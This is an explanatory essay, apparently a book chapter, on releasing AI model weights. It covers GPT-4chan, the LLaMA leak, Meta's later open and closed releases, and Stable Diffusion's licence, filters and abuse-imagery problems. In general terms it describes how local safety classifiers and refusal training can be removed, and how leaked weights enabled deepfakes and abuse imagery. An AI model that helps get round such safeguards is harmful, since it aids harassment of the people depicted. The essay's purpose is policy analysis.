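Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, commented on GPT-4chan's discussion page. According to a report copied in the AI Incident Database, she saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model but objected to making it freely available. She proposed gated access like that used for medical datasets. Applicants would register, describe their research and sign an agreement on how they would use the model. One of the medical datasets she named also requires a course in research ethics.

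In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, Kilcher asked her for a concrete harm that access to this model had caused and that would be impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This argument about marginal risk is partly sound. GPT-J and the forum posts were already public, so a programmer with enough computing power could have built the same model. The Middlebury team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing three years earlier.

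But a public model can still add risk by saving people that work, and a list of swear words can't reply to a conversation. Kilcher was also asking for proof of harm within days of the release, when nobody could see what people were doing with their private copies. His own bots had already shown that the model could fill a forum with abuse, but not how much worse this made a board where people already wrote such posts every day, or what the bots would do elsewhere.

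AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. That unexpected result gave researchers a reason to examine the model or the test, but approved researchers could have checked it without a public download.

### What Hugging Face could do

Hugging Face first switched off the tool that let visitors try GPT-4chan on the model's page, then blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022). Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, called the forum experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said his staff would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked them.

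On 7 June, five days after the joint advice from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21, Delangue announced that Hugging Face had rushed out a first version of gating. The company wanted a way to admit only researchers, but it blocked downloads indefinitely. People had already put copies elsewhere, so the block removed the most convenient source but did not delay anyone willing to look for another. People who study hate speech also lost that source, including those who would have accepted the conditions Oakden-Rayner proposed.

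### What the research community could do

None of the rules in force applied to Kilcher. He had not submitted a paper to NeurIPS, so no reviewer could flag his work or ask whether an ethics board had approved an experiment on forum users. The joint recommendations were optional even for the companies that wrote them. The Stanford proposal covered only developers who agreed to take part.

Researchers could still criticise him publicly. On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had written the Stanford proposal with two others, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it, according to The Gradient. The statement called the deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and noted that the forum had been linked to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before.

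Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but also objected to the statement. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil options. He had a point about fairness, since hundreds of professionals were condemning one man for breaking an unwritten rule. Still, a public response to a clear case is one way for a community to establish such a rule, though this statement gave less guidance on whether to publish weights because its title and main charge concerned the bots.

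The condemnation also came two weeks after Hugging Face had restricted the model, so it could only influence later releases, by showing other developers that they might be condemned too. That threat works best on people who need the signatories' good opinion to get a job or a grant. Kilcher had his own audience, and his video quickly drew tens of thousands of views. If the project was an attention-seeking stunt, as critics had said, condemning it may have given him more of the attention he wanted. He defended the experiment to Fortune partly by saying that it had started a discussion.

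Persuasion might have worked better before the release, as it had with Connor Leahy, who invited objections to his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. Kilcher announced his model when it was already available.

He remained in the field after the condemnation. More than a year later, his Hugging Face profile still listed the GPT-4chan page, along with his membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot.

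## LLaMA: weights for approved researchers, and the leak

Kilcher built GPT-4chan on GPT-J, which existed because OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020 and offered it only through a hosted API.

In July 2020 Leahy, who had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2, started a Discord server with Sid Black and Leo Gao for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. The group became EleutherAI, which published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. All were much smaller than GPT-3. GPT-J, for example, has 6 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told US senators that the founders thought OpenAI's decision had stifled research on the technology's abilities, limits and biases.

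### EleutherAI's case for publishing

In a blog post defending the project, EleutherAI argued that some important safety research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study what a model's internal calculations do, which they can't do through an API that returns only text. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that researchers could safely study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. It would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

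EleutherAI also thought that withholding the weights came too late. It thought more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, which had shown that a fairly simple method worked. It argued that any well-funded group could rebuild the model if volunteers with donated computing power could, and named six large models that other developers had already built. It expected the most dangerous 1% of abusers to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

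EleutherAI gave no data for either percentage, and the argument depends heavily on its figure for abusers. If a few capable groups do nearly all the harm, withholding weights protects almost nobody. But the history of face-swapping suggests that many people with little skill can harm many victims once the tools become easy to use. For such harms, publishing weights could matter a good deal even if every government already had its own model.

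EleutherAI did not favour delaying release as a defence against false and manipulative text either. It said troll farms and recommendation algorithms were far more serious threats, and society needed to study the attacks and develop countermeasures. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not". He thought the group could have the most influence by giving access to academics and others with few resources.

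This is a better version of the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, since EleutherAI could point to models that others had already built. But those developers had mostly not let the public download them. By Biderman's account, three of EleutherAI's models were each the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out, so the public had not been able to download an open-source model of that size before.

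### OPT-175B and Galactica

In May 2022 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3, and published the logbook in which its engineers had recorded the training. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers could now build applications on a fairly modest computing budget instead of training a model themselves. She also expected them to "pull it apart" and look for flaws. Meta's team had tested the model for hate speech and stereotypes, but she said much more remained to be done.

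Later that year, in November 2022, Meta put up a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific writing. Users soon posted examples of authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta took the demonstration down after about three days. It left the weights available to everyone, so anyone able to run the model could still use it.

### From announcement to leak in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta kept the models fairly small and trained them on a great deal of text. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, they matched or beat much larger models, including GPT-3, on benchmarks. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes, compared with 350 for OPT-175B.

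Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but people had to apply to download the weights, and Meta decided case by case. It would consider academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. An independent researcher did not obviously fit any of these categories. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, with a focus on research. Meta said it chose these terms to maintain integrity and prevent misuse.

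On 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, one week after Meta started taking requests for access, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone also asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add the torrent link.

Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. If so, the weights of OPT-175B had not leaked publicly in the ten months since their gated release. Their recipients may have been more careful, but they also had less reason to leak a model that hardly anyone could run at home.

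The most detailed account of the leak comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who answered questions from The Verge on 6 March and posted the transcript under his username, shawwn. He understood that Meta sent each approved applicant a download link, and that one applicant had leaked the files and accidentally left the link in the torrent. Presser found the link and publicized it, and people used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta, which disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to fetch them from there. He assumed that thousands of people got the model this way.

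Presser was making an informed guess about the leaker. He thought Meta could identify the person by comparing the link with its records, which might have deterred future leakers.

Meta told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. On 20 March, seventeen days after the leak, an agent for the company sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository. Meta (2023) claimed in the notice that all or most of the forks also infringed its rights, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories. This removed a convenient way to get the weights, but not the weights themselves, which Presser's script downloaded from another service. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero reported a similar request about a page on that site and invited both sides to discuss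 it in public. The weights were also available as torrents, which neither GitHub nor Hugging Face could take down.

### The senators' letter and the time gained

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They agreed that open models can help research and competition. But they said that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and that it appeared not to have assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it was tracking how people used the copies, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They requested answers by 15 June.

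They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. Refusal training might have stopped a careless user, but not one who knew how to fine-tune the model.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told employees at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to open science. No written answer to the senators appears to be public, so the number of people Meta approved, which would help most in judging Meta's access controls, is unknown.

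Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that publishing LLaMA did not pose an unacceptable risk. He said it was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than EleutherAI's models. He also pointed to Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, which was already public and, in his view, even better.

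Had nobody leaked LLaMA, a comparable model, Falcon, would still have been public by early June, within about three and a half months of Meta's announcement. That is a rough estimate of the delay gated access could have achieved, and the leak cut it to one week. OpenAI's hosted access to GPT-3 achieved a much longer delay. About two years passed before a freely downloadable model of similar size, BLOOM, was released under a licence that restricted its use.

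### Many recipients, many points of failure

Every approved researcher holds a complete copy, so one leak is as bad as a hundred. Suppose Meta approves *n* people, and each has the same small probability *p* of letting the weights out within a few months, whether deliberately, by carelessness or because someone steals a password. Suppose also that each person's chance is independent of the others'. The probability that nobody leaks the weights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the results are:

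| Approved recipients | Probability of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research groups. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA by July, but did not say how many it had granted.

Better vetting offers limited protection. To keep the risk of a leak at 10% with 1,000 recipients, Meta would need people who each had about a one in 9,500 chance of leaking the weights. An application form can show that someone works at a university, but it can hardly distinguish a risk of one in 9,500 from a risk of one in 1,000.

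The assumptions simplify reality. Some recipients are more careless than others, which makes a leak slightly more likely for a given average risk. Sharing a copy makes a leak less likely, because if fifty approved researchers use one copy on a university server, a weak password there is one point of failure rather than fifty. Solaiman, who had called gated downloads unreliable before the leak, pointed to the way researchers share things within their circles.

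The surest way to prevent such a leak is to keep the weights on the developer's own machines and let researchers work there, as the senators suggested. The weights then need guarding in only one place, but interpretability research becomes much harder unless the developer provides far more access than an ordinary API does.

### Who gained from the weights

Stanford researchers made Alpaca, one of the first well-known models built on LLaMA, by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. According to VentureBeat, they had Meta's permission to use the weights, so they did not need the leaked copy. They opened a public demonstration and withdrew it soon afterwards. The senators attributed the withdrawal to incorrect information and troubling answers, though the headline of the Gizmodo report they cited also mentions rising costs.

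*Runaway LLaMA* reports that Stanford withheld the trained weights while it discussed them with Meta. After the leak, Meta's access restrictions mainly hindered the people who obeyed them. The article notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CyberScoop much the same.

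Researchers without institutional standing did benefit, at least if they could program. Presser recalled that people on Twitter had decided within days that LLaMA was bad. He blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which made word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. After he changed them, he thought LLaMA wrote nearly as well as GPT-3. He estimated that the largest version could run on a single high-end processor that anyone could rent for about $2 an hour, whereas a model of GPT-3's size usually needed eight.

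Willison writes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that earlier open models had never been both useful and easy to run on his own hardware. That changed in March 2023 with LLaMA and llama.cpp, another programmer's software for running it on an ordinary computer. These reports come from two enthusiasts, and nobody knows how many others did serious work with a leaked copy. Their gain was also limited, because they could experiment at home but had no licence to publish what they built or start a business with it.

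### Misuse that people observed and misuse they predicted

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, immediately warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," The Verge reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, feared that distributing models with poorly understood abilities more widely would make it more likely that someone found a dangerous ability. But Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper methods. His company was leading an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data.

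The senators' letter contained little evidence of actual misuse. They wrote that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, a dating app, but the headline of the Vice article they cited says only that people were trying to use it to improve their matches. Using a chatbot to talk to matches without telling them is deceptive, but much less serious than the fraud and crime the senators feared. The letter also mentioned LLaMA's answers about crime and self-harm, which showed what the model would write on request but not that anyone had used such an answer to hurt someone.

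The senators' letter cited no cases of LLaMA being misused, but it came only three months after the leak, so this was weak evidence that the model did little harm. The senators also wrote that people had used ChatGPT, a closed product, for malware, phishing and fraud. Measuring LLaMA's marginal risk would require cases in which ChatGPT's safeguards or account bans stopped an abuser who then succeeded with LLaMA.

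### Why Meta opened Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2, including its weights, for research and commercial use. Meta argued that open models would give start-ups and researchers tools they could not afford to build. It also claimed that openness was safer, because many developers would test the models and quickly find and fix their problems. Meta had already shared programming tools such as PyTorch openly, and they had become industry standards.

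Meta had prepared this release more carefully than the first. Its own staff and outside testers had tried to provoke harmful answers from the chat versions, and Meta used the results to train those versions further. It also published a guide to responsible use and a list of prohibited uses. Before the AI Safety Summit later that year, Meta cited the guide and the research paper as evidence of its careful approach.

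The safety argument is strongest for future versions, because Meta can't repair copies that other people already run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this objection at a Senate hearing later in July, according to Senator Blumenthal's office. He called the growth of open models "a very dangerous path" because their developers lose all control over them.

Meta also had commercial reasons. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta among the companies that support open models for business reasons, and mentions that big companies want to "commoditize their complements," which means making the things customers use alongside their own products cheap or free. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving models away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI,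 which sells access to them.

The licence was consistent with that reading, since it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals and contrasted it with the altruistic tone of the announcement.

Meta did not cite the leak as a reason for opening Llama 2, but the leak probably affected the decision. Restricting access again would have meant vetting a large number of applicants, and the restriction on the first LLaMA had lasted a week.

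### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Meta kept publishing the weights of its Llama models until 8 April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it the company's first AI model without open weights. People could use Muse Spark on Meta's website and in its app, while selected partners received a private preview of the API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

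Meta returned to open weights four months later, on 10 August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, the licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models and has no list of forbidden uses. Meta also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

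By 22 October Lambert had listed a "Muse Spark Open" among models with downloadable weights. Its licence, which is stricter than Muse Glimmer's, restricts how people may use the model and requires companies that offer it as a service to get a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these custom terms.

Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words with Muse Glimmer. Fortune (2026) reports that he argued against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies and presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones, an argument central to that year's dispute over open weights. Constellation Research gives a more commercial explanation for the release, saying that the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control of their models. These explanations are compatible, and neither is about misuse. Since LLaMA,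 Meta has either kept the weights of its main language models on its own servers or let the public download them, and it has not gone back to choosing recipients case by case.

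## Stable Diffusion: an open image model with a use-restricting licence

Six months before LLaMA leaked, the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked, days before their public release. Its developers were still giving them only to researchers. Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, and the start-up Stability AI released it in August 2022.

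Stability AI first gave testers hosted access to Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day. The company then let researchers apply for the weights, which Hugging Face stored. Kirn (2022), in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, reported this step on 10 August, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access. From 22 August anyone could download the weights. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that one crucial difference from similar models was that "they released the whole thing."

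By Solaiman's account, the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August and records that the model reportedly leaked on 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The entry is based on a single report. If its date is right, the restriction on the weights lasted about a week, and the public could get a copy five days before the official release.

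According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, in the weeks before publication the company drew on data from its tests and worked with legal and ethics staff at Hugging Face. It released the model with a use-restricting licence and a classifier to screen the images. Both safeguards depended heavily on the person running the model.

### The contrast with DALL-E 2

OpenAI had announced its image generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. The company offered only hosted access at first and added an API seven months later, according to Solaiman. Its filters prevented users from making images of public figures or content it considered too toxic. Stable Diffusion did similar things but had no such filters, ETCentric reported.

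If the two models are comparable, OpenAI's restrictions were effective for about four months, until people could use Stable Diffusion to make images that OpenAI's filter refused. OpenAI still controlled use of its own service, which mattered for people who would not bother to install another program.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* argues that OpenAI had good reason to start slowly but kept its test closed for too long, and cites Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as proof. Their example proved that a company could attract users with easier access, but 4chan users were already making fake pornography of celebrities. OpenAI's ban on images of public figures would have made this much harder.

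Publishing the weights also spared users nearly all of the cost of having such a model. Stability AI had trained it for a month on a cluster of 4,000 expensive processors, but a user could run it on a home graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory and get a picture in a few seconds. Meta's OPT-175B was far too large to run on a home graphics card.

### A filter on the user's own computer

The classifier in the Stable Diffusion package checks a picture after the model generates it. If the classifier recognises unwanted content, the program withholds the picture.

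Users who run Stable Diffusion on a home computer control the program that calls the classifier, so they can delete that step or ignore the result instead of having to trick the classifier. The model's weights work the same either way. Stability AI openly acknowledged this, writing that users could "readily" adjust the classifier's settings. It described the classifier's purpose as removing outputs "that may not be desired by the model user."

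A filter that users can turn off makes sense for blocking images they didn't ask for, such as an accidental nude when a teacher requests a picture of a beach. But the person who most needs protection from a fake nude is usually the one depicted, who has no control over the settings. A user who sets out to make such an image can turn the filter off.

The classifier probably still stopped some accidents and some half-hearted attempts. Nobody appears to have measured how many users left it on.

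### A licence that forbids harmful uses

Stability AI's other safeguard was a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which restricts how a model can be used. Developers first proposed such licences in 2018. The faceswap developers had been unable to forbid pornography because they used the GPL, which doesn't allow such restrictions.

Stable Diffusion's licence descends directly from one by BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM. BigScience (2022) dated its licence 19 May and said it wanted to protect the community from inappropriate uses, not to impose its values on users. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, BigScience drew on the model's documentation, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act for the restrictions.

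The BLOOM licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), has 13 restrictions. One requires anyone who publishes text from the model, even in a tweet, to state clearly that a machine wrote it. A user objected to that clause on the discussion page *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, opened by yjernite. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that BigScience later wrote a general version for other models and called it "OpenRAIL" because people had asked whether they could redistribute BLOOM.

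Stable Diffusion's version, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), keeps 11 of the 13 restrictions. It forbids people to use the model to:

- break any applicable law
- exploit or harm minors
- spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- generate or spread personal information that could harm someone
- defame or harass people
- make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights
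- discriminate against people for their behaviour or personality, or for a legally protected characteristic (two separate clauses)
- exploit the vulnerabilities of a group in a way that could cause harm
- give medical advice or interpret medical results
- produce information for policing, courts, immigration or asylum, such as predictions of who will commit a crime.

Several of these restrictions make more sense for BLOOM than for an image generator. The licence doesn't mention pornography, deepfakes or consent. A fake nude posted to humiliate a colleague would break the harassment clause, but it is less clear that the clause covers one its maker never shares.

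CompVis dropped two restrictions, one on undisclosed machine-written text and one on impersonating other people. The second might have helped against some deepfakes, though a pornographic picture of a celebrity does not always impersonate her. Some other licences directly forbid synthesising or altering a person's appearance or voice without informed consent. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues identified this type of clause in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which compared 77 clauses from seven licences.

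### How the restrictions are meant to travel

The licence's use restrictions also apply to modified versions of the model, since otherwise people could avoid them by modifying it. This works somewhat like the GPL, except that the licence passes on prohibitions as well as freedoms. A company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw furniture can sell its version under its own terms, but those terms must forbid the same uses. The company must also give customers a copy of the original licence and require its users to obey the restrictions.

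The definition of a derived model covers changed copies of the weights and new models trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion to perform similarly. Offering the model through a website counts as distribution, so the duty still applies to a company that keeps its altered weights on a server.

The licence also reserves the developers' right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though they have no means of remotely restricting weights that users have downloaded. It asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which some users feared would force them to adopt every new version, even a worse one. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, explains that BigScience had intended this requirement for serious failures, and that a later template left it out.

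### Who could enforce the licence

CompVis wrote in the licence's preamble that it had added the restrictions so that the licensor could enforce them. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell thought the text left too many questions open. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), he imagined that BigScience published a model, another company improved it, and a stranger used the improved version to harass him. He could not tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company that improved the model had to.

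The trouble is partly that the licence requires anyone who passes on the model to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but doesn't specify who can enforce them. It also doesn't clearly oblige anyone to act against an abuser. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could require developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and could let victims enforce the terms themselves. Letting victims enforce them would help most, because a harassed person has a stronger reason to sue than a developer who may never hear of the case.

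The RAIL Initiative recommends that a developer who finds a violation first contact the person responsible, then ask the host to remove the offending model, and go to court only as a last resort. Other people can report violations too. For a published model, asking the host is the most promising step, because the model's page is public and the host can act without a lawsuit. Meta made such a request to GitHub after the LLaMA leak. Asking a host is little help against someone who makes pictures at home and shares them under a false name.

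A more basic problem with enforcing the licence in court is that copyright may not protect the weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that American copyright law probably doesn't, because model weights are the functional product of an automatic process and courts could treat them as a procedure. A licence permits what the owner could otherwise forbid, so if nobody owns copyright in the weights, people may not need that permission.

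A developer could instead argue that the user broke a contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a torrent may not have done so. American copyright law may also override state contract claims that try to restrict the copying of unprotected material. Henderson and Lemley argue that policymakers shouldn't rely on the terms until a court has tested them, though they don't claim that every such case would fail.

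By late 2024 they knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although companies had suspended accounts on their own services. They considered Stable Diffusion a perfect test case because many people had used it to make non-consensual intimate imagery. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used altered open models for this purpose, but brought the civil claim under state law and didn't rely on the developers' licences. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) still described the clauses as untested in court.

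Legal costs don't fully explain this record, since some of the companies that write these terms are very large and lawyers might take serious cases for free. A developer may also avoid suing because a judge might agree with Henderson and Lemley, and that defeat would weaken every similar licence.

They prefer laws that distinguish good uses from bad ones, and warn that private restrictions can discourage legitimate research. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licence terms. It requires developers of generators to mark synthetic content and to make licensees preserve the system's ability to add the mark. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours. By contrast, the copyright permission in Stable Diffusion's licence is irrevocable.

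### Many adopters, fewer who pass the terms on

The licences spread quickly all the same. McDuff and colleagues counted them among the models on Hugging Face that had any licence:

| Date | Models under a RAIL licence | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

Image generators were the most common type of model under RAIL licences, largely because of Stable Diffusion and the many models derived from it. Anyone who published a modified Stable Diffusion had to keep the restrictions, so the number of RAIL-licensed models is a weak measure of how many developers thought about misuse. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads instead, RAIL licences fell from second place to fourth.

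The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues found use restrictions on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The number of restricted models had nearly doubled since January 2024, to about 78,000, but their share had fallen. The two studies behind these figures may have grouped licences differently. Some developers have also dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

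In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) classed 19% of licensed models as having licences written specially for machine learning. They also traced the licences into software that used the models. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models, and kept the 136,375 repositories whose code ran a model rather than only mentioning it in a comment.

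Only 0.4% of the links from a model with a machine-learning licence led to a repository that also had one. Across all licence types, 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Jewitt and colleagues call this systemic non-compliance.

The figures probably overstate the violations. A program may contain only a model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when it runs, in which case the programmer has published code under a permissive licence but has not copied the weights. Stable Diffusion's licence exempts accompanying code from the duty to include the restrictions, though it requires people to make their users obey them. Whether a missing notice breaks the licence depends on how the program delivers the model, which a comparison of licence categories doesn't show.

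There is less doubt about modified models, whose makers do distribute weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces families of models on Hugging Face and finds that the earlier models tend to have restrictive licences, including Stable Diffusion's, while their descendants tend to have permissive ones. Many who dropped the terms may never have read them. Jewitt and colleagues' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so most would have been easy to avoid.

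None of these studies measures whether people obeyed the restrictions. The presence of a licence file doesn't show whether someone is using the model harmfully. Scanning software can find programs that use a model, but it usually can't detect what people do with them. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking", and they suggest watermarks, methods for identifying models derived from another model, and a public place for complaints.

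### Why advocates of open source object

The RAIL Initiative states that its licences are not open source. The Open Source Definition doesn't allow a licence to forbid particular fields of use. At a webinar on the question, summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some people proposed the name "responsible source" instead.

The dispute is partly about names, but it has practical consequences. A developer may be unable to combine a restricted model with GPL code, because the GPL doesn't allow extra restrictions. A hospital that adapted Stable Diffusion to help interpret scans would break the ban on medical uses, even if it had tested the system thoroughly. The RAIL Initiative advises people in that position to ask the developer for separate permission, which adds work for careful institutions but not for anyone who ignores the licence.

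The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, raised a different objection in April 2026. As quoted on Slashdot, it argues that these licences don't require developers to release what users need to control their computing, such as the training data, settings and source code. A company can attach ethical rules to a model that outsiders can't fully study, and use the rules to exercise power over them. This is a fair criticism of the label "responsible", but a weaker reason to prefer permissive licences, which don't require developers to publish their training data either.

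### Removing sexual images from the training data

A developer can also try to limit what the model learns. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on part of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the internet, assembled by the German non-profit LAION. LAION selected this part with a program that predicted how beautiful people would find each picture, based on ratings from early testers. The program's score did not measure whether a picture was safe. LAION warned that it could not rule out harmful content in the full dataset, even in safe mode, and an earlier collection was known to contain pornography and racist material, as ActuIA reported.

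Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Users cannot switch off this safeguard as they can the classifier, because the model was trained on few such images. Developers of language models have since filtered their training text for similar reasons.

But users could keep the old model. Many complained that version 2 drew bodies badly and was worse at imitating celebrities and artists, and Stability AI relaxed the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. Many hobbyists still preferred version 1.5, which Runway had published in October, and they could fine-tune it to restore or add whatever they wanted, including the faces of named people. The filtered model could have prevented much more if it had been the first one released to the public.

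### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Its researchers compared digital fingerprints of the linked pictures with those of known abuse images and, with help from child-protection organisations, confirmed more than 1,000 matches. The true number was probably higher, because some links were dead and fingerprints work best on material that investigators have already catalogued.

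LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups. These steps did not affect copies of the original list that people had already saved, or models already trained on it.

Stable Diffusion might have been able to make abuse images even if its training data had contained none, because a model that has learned from legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two. Removing the illegal images from the training data is necessary in any case, since each one records a real crime, but removing the legal pornography as well does more to limit what the model can produce. The Stanford researchers recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safeguards.

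In April 2024 Stability AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta, the model host Civitai and other companies signed Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments that the child-protection group Thorn had organised with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, to test models before release for the ability to produce it, and to keep working on the problem afterwards. A company can fulfil these commitments only for models that it still controls.

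Runway's page for version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, nearly two years after the release. Runway gave no public explanation, so it is uncertain whether the Stanford report was the reason. Programs that downloaded the weights from that page stopped working until someone changed the link. Other users had already saved the files, and a copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under a new account, so the disruption to developers was brief and the model was not hard to find.

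### What the Internet Watch Foundation recorded

The best-known counts of abuse images made with AI come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down. In October 2023 it reported that users of one dark web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. In January 2026 it reported finding 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

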